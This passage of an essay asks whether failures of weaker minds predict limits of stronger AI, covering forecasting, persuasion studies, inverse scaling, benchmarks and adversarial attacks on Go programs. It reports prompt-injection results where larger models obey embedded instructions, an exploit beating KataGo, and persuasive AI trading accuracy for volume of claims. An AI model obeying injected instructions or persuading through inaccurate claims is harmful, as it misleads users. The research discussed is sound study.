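Kelly doubts that anyone could build a system that is better at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose machine can't outperform specialised ones. That may well be true, but humans are general-purpose too, and a superintelligence would have to outperform them, not the best possible specialist at each task. It could also use specialised programs itself, as people do when they consult a chess program.

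He also asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the maximum. The step from apes to humans isn't evidence of this, because one step doesn't show that another is possible. The physicist David Deutsch argues that in one important sense there is no further step.

### Deutsch's universality argument

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, set out his view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In outline, it goes like this:

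1. A mind is a physical system, and a universal computer can simulate any physical system, given enough time and memory.
2. A human with enough time and paper can carry out any computation, one step at a time.
3. To understand something is to have a good explanation of it, and humans can create and understand any explanation.
4. So another mind could be faster than ours or have more memory, but it couldn't understand anything that is in principle beyond us.

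On this view, the step from apes to humans was enormous because apes can't create explanations and humans can create any. A step like that can happen only once, so it isn't a precedent for a similar step from humans to a superintelligence. Deutsch makes a similar point about numerals. With the digits 0 to 9 and the rule that a digit's value depends on its position, people can write any whole number. Someone might invent a more compact system, but it couldn't express a whole number that the old one can't.

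Most people in the field accept something like Premise 1, though it is not proven. Genewein and colleagues rely on a version of it and call it a widely accepted conjecture.

Premise 2 is true if we ignore time and mistakes. Alan Turing based his 1936 model of a computer on a clerk working with pencil and paper. But carrying out a computation only requires following rules, and some universal computers have rules so simple that a well-trained chimpanzee might manage each step. So this ability probably isn't what separates humans from apes, and the argument has to depend on premise 3.

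Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because people can follow rules without understanding what they are doing. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Similarly, a clerk could work through every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and still not understand what it had discovered.

Deutsch's main reason for premise 3 is that an explanation humans could never understand would be like a supernatural realm, which we have no good reason to believe in. But some natural explanations could be too complicated for us, even though nobody could give an example of one. Many people never understand quantum theory. Deutsch would probably say that they lack background knowledge or interest. That may be true of most of them, but nobody has tested whether it's true of them all.

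### From principle to practice

Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion covers only what humans can do in principle. Kelly observes that all computation is equivalent only if you ignore time. He says this to cast doubt on human-like minds in silicon, but it is just as much a problem for using Deutsch's argument to reassure people about superintelligence.

A person working by hand, at one operation a second without breaks, would need about 63,000 years to do the computation that a language model with a trillion active parameters does to produce one token. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token, which comes to two trillion operations. Just writing down those parameters, at 2,000 to a page, would take 500 million pages.

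Even if all eight billion people on Earth shared the work, never slept and lost no time passing results to each other, they would produce only about one token every four minutes. A reply of 1,000 tokens would take them nearly three days, while a computer can produce the same reply in seconds.

Nobody would do this by hand, and Deutsch points out that people can use machines to make up for their limited speed and memory. But then the machine has the ability in practice. If a person asks an AI for a proof and gets one, that doesn't show that humans could have found it themselves. Comparing AI to people who use AI raises the same difficulty, which is why the experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition have only the technology of 2010.

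Understanding the result takes time too. Suppose an AI takes an afternoon to find an explanation that people would need 300 years to follow. Deutsch would still be right that humans can understand it, but that wouldn't help anyone who has to decide this week whether to act on it.

### Speed, memory and copying

Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that grow as computers get more powerful. An AI can take in information very quickly, and today's language models already read several books in seconds. More computing power lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, and its working memory can be far larger than a human's. It can move to better hardware. People can copy it along with everything it has learned, and the copies can pool their experiences.

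None of these advantages requires a kind of understanding that humans lack. Copying alone could make an enormous difference. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a human scientist, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once one AI system has learned the same job, its owner can make a million copies of it, given enough computers to run them.

Copying and sharing are especially important if culture is what separated humans from apes. The widest gap between the children and the chimpanzees was in learning from a demonstration, where the children scored 86 per cent and the chimpanzees 10. Human culture grows because people can pass on what they discover, but much is lost when they put it into speech and writing. Identical AI systems can share even the changes that training makes to their parameters. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent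 systems would eventually develop much faster than ours does. The cultural explanation therefore gives a reason to take the ambitious version of the argument seriously, even though it seemed to count against it.

These advantages also have limits. Genewein and colleagues caution that an AI can't always learn to make good decisions from a record of another AI's actions. They also cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that humans form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine without this constraint may never need such abstractions, and so may not learn to form them. Copies are also likely to share blind spots, so a million of them could be worth much less than a million independent experts.

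Speed helps only with the thinking part of a job. Kelly points out that nobody can hurry the metabolism of a cell, and that physicists who were a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn anything new. If a research project takes five years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments, making the thinking a thousand times faster would still leave a little over five years of work. To finish much sooner, the AI would have to get by with fewer or shorter experiments, which may well be possible, depending on the project.

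### How much one case can show

The modest version of the argument holds despite all these objections. A single counterexample refutes the general rule that the failures of weaker agents carry over to stronger ones, and many failures of apes clearly did not carry over to humans. It doesn't matter whether brains or culture made the difference, or whether there is a ladder of intelligence.

The ambitious version has much weaker support, since it relies on one case that people picked because of how it turned out. Most differences in ability between related species have had no such consequences. Chimpanzees beat orangutans on the physical tasks by 68 per cent to 59, but neither species has developed technology like ours. The case was also bound to be impressive, because only a species that had taken such a step could ask whether another is possible.

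Some people give a different reason to think that much better minds than ours are possible. Humans were the first species on Earth to build a civilisation, and in evolutionary terms they did it almost as soon as they were able to, so they are probably not much smarter than a species has to be to do it at all. I find this fairly convincing, but it doesn't show that there is another threshold like the one between apes and humans. Much better minds might not require one. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could barely fly, and within 70 years airliners were carrying hundreds of people across oceans, although aviation had passed no other threshold as sharp as getting off the ground.

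## Whether humans are near the limit in forecasting and persuasion

Even if much better minds than ours are possible, they would help little with a task people already do about as well as anyone could. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think some important tasks are like this. In a passage that *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes, they say many areas have a high "irreducible error", which no agent can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that humans are already near that limit.

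A reader on AI Snake Oil, their newsletter at the time, quotes their predictions for two such areas. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

This is a better argument than pointing out that no human has done something, because randomness in the world would stop a superintelligence too. It is also stronger because people have tried hard to get better at both forecasting and persuasion. Politicians and advertisers have long looked for better ways to persuade, and anyone who could forecast events even slightly better than the market could get rich. If most political advertising still has only small effects, and the best forecasters still get a lot wrong,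 perhaps there isn't much left to find. The same reader points out that people adapt when they notice someone thwarting their goals, so persuasion also has to overcome resistance that changes.

In 2022, Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one has to plan. For near-term events, a sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin. Further ahead, small uncertainties build up until the sophisticated forecast is no better than the rule of thumb. They conclude that an AI engineer would be far better than a human engineer, but that an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any, over a human one with AI advisers.

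Barak and Edelman's evidence includes Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, but members of parliament only 0.7 and the heads of large companies 0.85. If this kind of ability helped as much with long-term decisions as it does in medicine, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent.

The same figures also show scores rising with company size, which points the other way. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 above average, those with 25 to 249 scored 0.6, and those with 250 or more scored 0.85. Running a large company presumably takes more long-term planning than running a small one. Companies also choose their leaders for many reasons besides test scores, such as contacts and experience, so the scores don't show how much a far more able leader would achieve. One commenter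 on the essay adds that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works much better than ours, so the essay would have to show that no such strategy exists.

### What an error rate can show

The claim that humans are near the limit is really two claims, that irreducible error is high and that human error is not much higher. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has real limits but points out that their existence doesn't show that humans are close to them. Finding out how close humans are would require measuring irreducible error separately from human error.

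Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Let *p* be the probability of the event given all the information available. Somebody who forecasts *f* should then expect a score of

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Better judgement can reduce the first term to zero but can't reduce the second. If an event really has a 10 per cent chance, even a perfect forecaster will score 0.09 on average.

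But nobody observes *p*, so a forecaster's record does not show whether a better score was possible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 1,000 events, and 100 of them happen. The forecaster's score is 0.09. If each event had a 10 per cent chance, no one could have done better. But if the available information was enough to tell which 100 events would happen, a perfect score of zero was possible.

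Repeating the same case many times can separate irreducible error from error that better information would remove. If two identical events each have a 10 per cent chance, their outcomes will differ 18 per cent of the time, and half of that, 0.09, is the irreducible squared error. Laboratories can often repeat a measurement, but nobody can rerun an election, and elections that look alike in the records may differ in ways that a better-informed forecaster would know about.

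When events can't be repeated, the error rate of human forecasters shows only that the irreducible error is no higher than that rate, and it could be lower. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar objection when it says that people with a lesser understanding of the world can't tell how random it is.

Agreement among experts doesn't show that they are near the limit. They may agree because they went to the same schools, read the same evidence and make the same mistakes. If anything, disagreement is more informative, since two experts who give different probabilities for the same event can't both be right. Experts have stopped improving, but that doesn't show they are near the limit either, because they may lack something that a different agent would have.

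### What experts may lack

Sotala thinks one thing people often lack is feedback. People become experts by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. If they don't find out whether they were right, they can repeat the same mistakes for a whole career. He cites a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right.

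Intelligence analysts are especially relevant because geopolitical forecasting is part of their job. Their record might be poor because world events are mostly random, or because nobody scored their forecasts. Later forecasting tournaments scored participants, and some, called "superforecasters", consistently beat the others. This means that at least the typical forecaster was not at the limit.

A lack of feedback can also explain why everyone fails at a task that is easy for a machine. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network could tell which was which 97 per cent of the time. Eye doctors couldn't do this, and if surveyed, most would probably have said that the photographs didn't show a patient's sex. But they had never had a reason to learn, since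 they could normally look at the patient or the file.

The result also shows how much room is left, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. The same network was much worse at picking out smokers. Given a smoker and a non-smoker, it was right only 71 per cent of the time. We can't tell from the score alone whether a better network would remove the remaining error, or whether it is irreducible because some smokers' retinas look just like other people's.

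Protein structure prediction is the best-known case of experts who had stopped improving. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists wanted to predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have held a contest every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and are scored from 0 to 100. On the hardest proteins, which don't resemble any known structure, the best teams scored about 40 or less in every contest from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 on them in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020.

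*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes this as a human plateau, but the teams were already using computer programs. A group of methods had stalled, and people and machines together had failed to improve for ten years. That makes this case an even clearer warning against inferring a limit from a plateau.

Biologists also had good reason to believe that the task ceiling was much higher than 40. Around 1960, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen had shown that a small protein could fold back into its original shape by itself after he unfolded it. The sequence therefore had to contain most of the information that determines the shape, at least for proteins like that one. Laboratories could also determine the same structure more than once, so biologists knew roughly how much of the error came from the measurements. A score of about 90 is comparable to laboratory methods, so on this measure AlphaFold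 closed most of the gap between earlier scores and the ceiling.

Nobody has an equivalent of Anfinsen's experiment for elections or arguments. That is why both sides can tell a plausible story about them.

### Persuasion

Experiments on AI persuasion at first seemed to support the idea of a low ceiling. In 2025, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, by Kobi Hackenburg and others, tested 720 messages about ten US political issues, written by 24 language models of very different sizes, on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of that advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

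The experiment varied only the size of the model, and each person read only a single message, so it did not show that AI was reaching the limit of political persuasion. Later that year Hackenburg and others published a larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in which 76,977 people talked with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing the prompt made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The prompt that worked best told the model to provide a lot of information. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate.

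Neither study compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. The table shows how many more points they moved towards the persuader's side than a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

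| Persuaders | Background and preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations each over their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
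| 43 of the same debaters, coached | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best of them could win £1,000. In the coaching sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw its instructions and looked up what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their one-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

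The AI was well ahead of these 56 debaters, and none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average. Without the AI results, the debaters would have looked as if they had reached the limit of the task. They had prepared thoroughly and had money at stake, the statistical model found no measurable difference in persuasiveness among them, and a further eight hours of coaching hardly helped.

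The most likely reason for the AI's lead is that it gave people more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

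The result counts against the idea that people were near the limit of persuasion, because the AI persuaded the audience further than the human debaters did. The debaters were held back by their own typing and thinking speed, and partly by the experiment, which didn't let them paste in prepared text. At the same length and speed, the AI was no better than the best people, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that humans lost here for the same reason they lost at chess, because they were slow.

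Their actual prediction is narrower, though, and these three experiments don't test it, because changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's own interest. The fourth experiment comes slightly closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for it. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. But this is a very small sacrifice, and many donors were probably glad to make it, so the result shows little about whether an AI could persuade someone to give away their savings.

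Barak and Edelman are sceptical about social manipulation in general, and joke that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. But a dog trainer can often get the bone by offering something the dog likes better. The experiments show that skill makes a difference when people hold an opinion fairly loosely, but not whether it helps get someone to give up something they really want to keep, which is the kind of case Barak and Edelman have in mind.

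The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led, but only by 1.5 points. For donations, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. An AI that could talk to people repeatedly might have a more lasting influence, though nobody has tested this.

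The experiments suggest that the audience's reading speed may be one limit on persuasion, though they don't show how far above humans the limit lies. The AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes roughly eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of about four points. If that pattern continued, tripling them again would add another four points, but reading them would take about 24 minutes, and most people would probably skim or leave. A superintelligence that tried to persuade people by making more claims would therefore soon be limited by how fast they read, however quickly it could write.

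That limit applies only to one strategy. A better persuader might need only two or three claims if it could work out which ones would matter to the listener. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 52 per cent another approach could have won over. The experiments also do not show whether people might be better at persuading friends or patients, or at persuading face to face.

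### Forecasting

There is less evidence on forecasting, and it has changed quickly. An article from May 2025 was titled *Why humans are still much better than AI at forecasting the future*. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model on its test, ForecastBench, was not far behind superforecasters, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better). In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won a seasonal cup on the forecasting website Metaculus for the first time.

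A single win doesn't show that AI is now better than the best human forecasters. Suppose two forecasters' true average scores differ by 0.02, as on ForecastBench, and the difference on any one question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 50 independent questions, the worse forecaster would come out ahead about one time in six. In a tournament with many entrants, it is even more likely that some weaker forecaster will beat the best one by luck. But the win would be unlikely if AI were still far behind, and a series of such wins would be strong evidence that it had overtaken people.

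Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* informally compares two AI forecasters and a human superforecaster on how likely it is that the frequency of colds will halve by 2040. FutureSearch's AI estimated 7 per cent after five minutes, at a cost of $8, and cited 212 sources. Preseen's AI estimated 8.8 per cent, and the human estimated 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how she read the question.

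Astral Codex Ten described the closeness of the answers as impressive, and it does suggest that the AI systems reason about such questions somewhat as a skilled person does. But all three answers could be wrong, because they may rest on the same facts about how slowly medicine usually advances. No one will know the outcome for years, and even then, one outcome can't show whether the right probability was 7 per cent or 30.

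According to the same post, Preseen also claims to have multiplied its starting money by 100,000 on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. If so, Kalshi's prices were far from the best possible forecasts, at least in the markets where Preseen traded. But this is a company's claim about itself, and a program can also make money by reacting to news faster than other traders, which takes no special foresight.

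*AI and Its Consequences* contains a direct bet against Narayanan and Kapoor. It gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026, and interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as ruling this out for at least a decade. The bet counts humans who work without AI help, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is especially about teams with simple automated tools, so the AI side could win the bet without refuting the prediction in its strongest form. It also matters a great deal how simple a tool has to be, because the success of a team whose tool is itself an AI forecaster would be little evidence of human ability.

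Even if AI clearly beat human forecasters, that would show only that the irreducible error is lower than the human error, not how much lower. If the best AI scored 0.075 on questions where superforecasters score 0.081, the lowest possible score might be 0.074 or 0.02. If very different systems all stopped improving at about the same score, that would be some evidence that the limit is near. Today's language models aren't different enough to provide this evidence, because they learn from much the same human writing and many can look up human forecasts.

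The limit also depends on what information the forecaster can get. Suppose a government has secretly decided to call an election in March. Outsiders might put the chance of a March election at 10 per cent, and with only public information they may be unable to reduce their error any further. A minister who was in the room knows about the decision. An AI that can read the minister's email, or get the minister to talk, can reduce the error further.

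## How well the failures of AI systems have predicted their successors

Researchers can give a new AI model the same test that an older one failed. Developers release stronger models every few months, so there is now a long record of what happened to earlier models' failures. Many of the best-known failures disappeared within a year or two. Others lasted, including one that people tried hard to fix.

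### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The inference from failure looks safest when models get worse at a task as they grow, because the trend points towards more failure. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. It drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won prizes. The organisers tested language models from several companies and kept some of the models private, so that contestants couldn't tailor a task to a particular model's quirks. The tasks were easy for people. Crowd workers agreed with the official answers on at least 98 per cent of the examples they checked.

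In one winner, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. The prompt gives ten worked examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose, then describes a man who takes a bet with a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of gaining $5, and happens to win. It was a bad bet because it loses nearly $47 on average. Small models guessed, but larger ones gave the wrong answer more and more consistently, apparently because they had picked up the pattern that winners had decided well.

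Extending these curves would have predicted that larger models would do still worse, but this held for only four of the 11 tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As PaLM's size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, and improved throughout on one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a reversal on Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100 per cent with GPT-4.

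| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, as it grew | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its typo | Fell, then rose | No overall result |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Fell, then rose | Poor |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning of a symbol, such as π = 462 | Fell | No result |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence that contains an instruction, without obeying it | Fell | No result |
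| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid logical inference | Fell, then rose | Nearly perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Fell | Mixed |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Fell, then rose | No result |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Fell, then rose | No result |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help answer a question | Fell | Good |
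| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Fell, then rose | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after many examples with the same answer | Rose | Nearly perfect |

The reversal was often incomplete. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest, and GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, though they call this speculative. NeQA asks, for instance, what a beagle is *not* a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A small model guesses. A medium-sized one knows that a beagle is a dog but misses the "not", so it picks "dog". A large one takes the "not" into account. On this account the medium-sized model scores badly because of an ability that the small one lacks. If a model gets only 10 per cent of varied two-choice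 questions right, it must be picking up something related to the answers, because choosing the opposite each time would score 90 per cent. A score well below chance can therefore mean that a model is closer to success than one that guesses. (Modus Tollens is an exception. The right answer there is always "Yes", so a model that merely starts to prefer "No" will score zero.)

Adding a single worked example to the prompt turned all four falling curves flat or U-shaped. When the example also included the reasoning, PaLM models of every size answered almost every Modus Tollens question correctly.

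Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave nine of the tasks to the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three scored above 98 per cent on Modus Tollens, and most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were nearly perfect. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. Memo Trap was again an exception, because Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it with extended reasoning than without.

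But Gema and colleagues then built new tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one prompt, they told the model that it had a board game and a video game, added some irrelevant facts, such as a 13 per cent chance that the games came from abroad, and asked how many games it had. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2. After reasoning at length, it multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. On a large set of such questions, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent as it reasoned for longer. So most of the old failures they retested had gone, but researchers could still find similar new ones when they looked.

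Unlike on most of the contest's tasks, performance on Prompt Injection first rose with model size and then fell. The smallest models couldn't copy the sentence they were given, somewhat larger ones could, and the largest increasingly obeyed an instruction inside the sentence instead. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to last, because developers train models to follow instructions and the models have no built-in way to tell whose instructions they are reading. It is still a practical problem for AI agents that read web pages and e-mail.

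### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A flat trend in small models can also mislead. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that one can't predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Accuracy stays at the level of guessing as models grow, then climbs steeply.

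In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of metric may create this apparent suddenness. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case, accuracy gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, while measures such as the probability of each correct token improve smoothly as models grow. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability *p*. As *p* rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its chance of getting the whole number right rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. The same arithmetic, in reverse, explains the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Schaeffer and colleagues also made vision systems appear to gain abilities suddenly, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

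*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smooth measure can miss the ability in question. Suppose that on multiple-choice questions with four options, one model always answers A with complete confidence and another gives every option 25 per cent. Neither does better than chance, yet their average Brier scores, summed over the four options, are 1.5 and 0.75. A model could therefore halve its error without getting better at answering the questions. The paper finds that some abilities appear only once a model's loss on its training text falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains under continuous measures. The survey also lists tasks where the jump remains, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

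A third view is that the supposed new abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) attributes this view to Lu and colleagues.

Each side is probably right about some tasks. On either view, the smaller models' scores of zero did not show that larger models would also fail. If the jump is an artefact of scoring, the smaller models were improving all along, but the scoring did not register it. If the jump is real, even a perfect measurement of the smaller models would not have revealed it. The dispute matters more for whether anybody could have predicted the success.

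The failures of weaker models have sometimes helped predict how well their successors would do. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI estimated how often the small models succeeded, rather than recording only whether they failed. The average of −log(pass rate) over a set of problems fell roughly as a power of compute. If, for example, −log(pass rate) on a single problem halved with each tenfold increase in compute, a pass rate of 0.1 per cent would rise to 3 per cent, then 18, 42 and 65 per cent. Anybody who ran the first of these models only ten times would probably see it fail every time.

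OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's performance were mostly accurate, except that it did worse than expected on the easiest problems. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method requires every model to have solved each problem at least once in many attempts. It therefore can't be used for tasks at which weaker models never succeed, the kind people usually cite when they argue for a limit.

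### How long hard benchmarks lasted

As models improve, test-makers write harder tests, and some of these were meant to stay hard for years.

| Test | Task | Early result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer the rule behind a grid puzzle from a few examples | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months |
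| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out and win a simple game without instructions | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Under 6 months |

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-2 comes from OpenAI's own table, whereas o3's comes from Chollet and colleagues, who made the test. An independent result from July makes Astra's score believable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent. On FrontierMath, the two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI, which runs the test, found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 in Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43. A few of the early failures may have been correct solutions marked wrong because the official answer was wrong, but such errors are unlikely to account for a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

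ARC-AGI-3 had the fastest turnaround, and its scores are the hardest to interpret. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without instructions. A model's score on a level is the ratio of the number of actions a good human player needed to the number the model needed, squared and capped at 1. A model that finishes a level in 100 actions when the human took 10 gets 1 per cent. If it cut its actions to 50, its score would quadruple to 4 per cent without the model solving anything new.

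After the launch, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Alberto called the last score both scandalously bad and scandalously good. Opus 5 then reached 30.2 per cent in July, about four times the previous record. A model could quadruple its score by halving the number of actions it takes, but Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before.

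The set-up around the model greatly affected its score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize, which runs the test, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model reached 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise older material instead of cutting it off. (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a smaller increase in its title, so the company may have used another baseline.) François Chollet, who created the tests, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to everybody and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3.

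ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its reasoning. The first score is the fairer comparison with older models. The second suggests that much of the shortfall in the first came from memory rather than reasoning.

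Outside help doesn't always reveal a general ability, though. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with software that researchers had written by hand for that game, but it scored zero on an unfamiliar one.

A high score may also overstate what has changed. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, although nobody has shown that it did. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Earlier models' failures on ARC-AGI-3 poorly predicted their successors' scores on that test, but may have better predicted how the successors would do on games nobody had prepared them for.

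Benchmarks haven't always been solved this quickly. On the original ARC-AGI test, which dates from 2019, GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger and better model, scored only about 5 per cent in 2024. Then, in December 2024, an early version of o3 that could reason at length scored 76 per cent. It would have been fair to conclude from the four years of earlier failures that making models bigger wasn't working, but wrong to conclude that language models would never solve such puzzles.

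### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs' tricks

The best-documented failure that lasted is in the board game Go, which the program KataGo plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

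The attacker loses even to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Letting KataGo search for longer helped only somewhat, and it still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

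KataGo's developer and other researchers then tried to repair this. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo trained on positions from the attack, after which it never lost to the original attacker. With some further training, at 8 per cent of the compute spent on the defence, the attacker won 92 per cent of games again.
- KataGo went through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist. It then lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had met. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of its compute, won 81 per cent.
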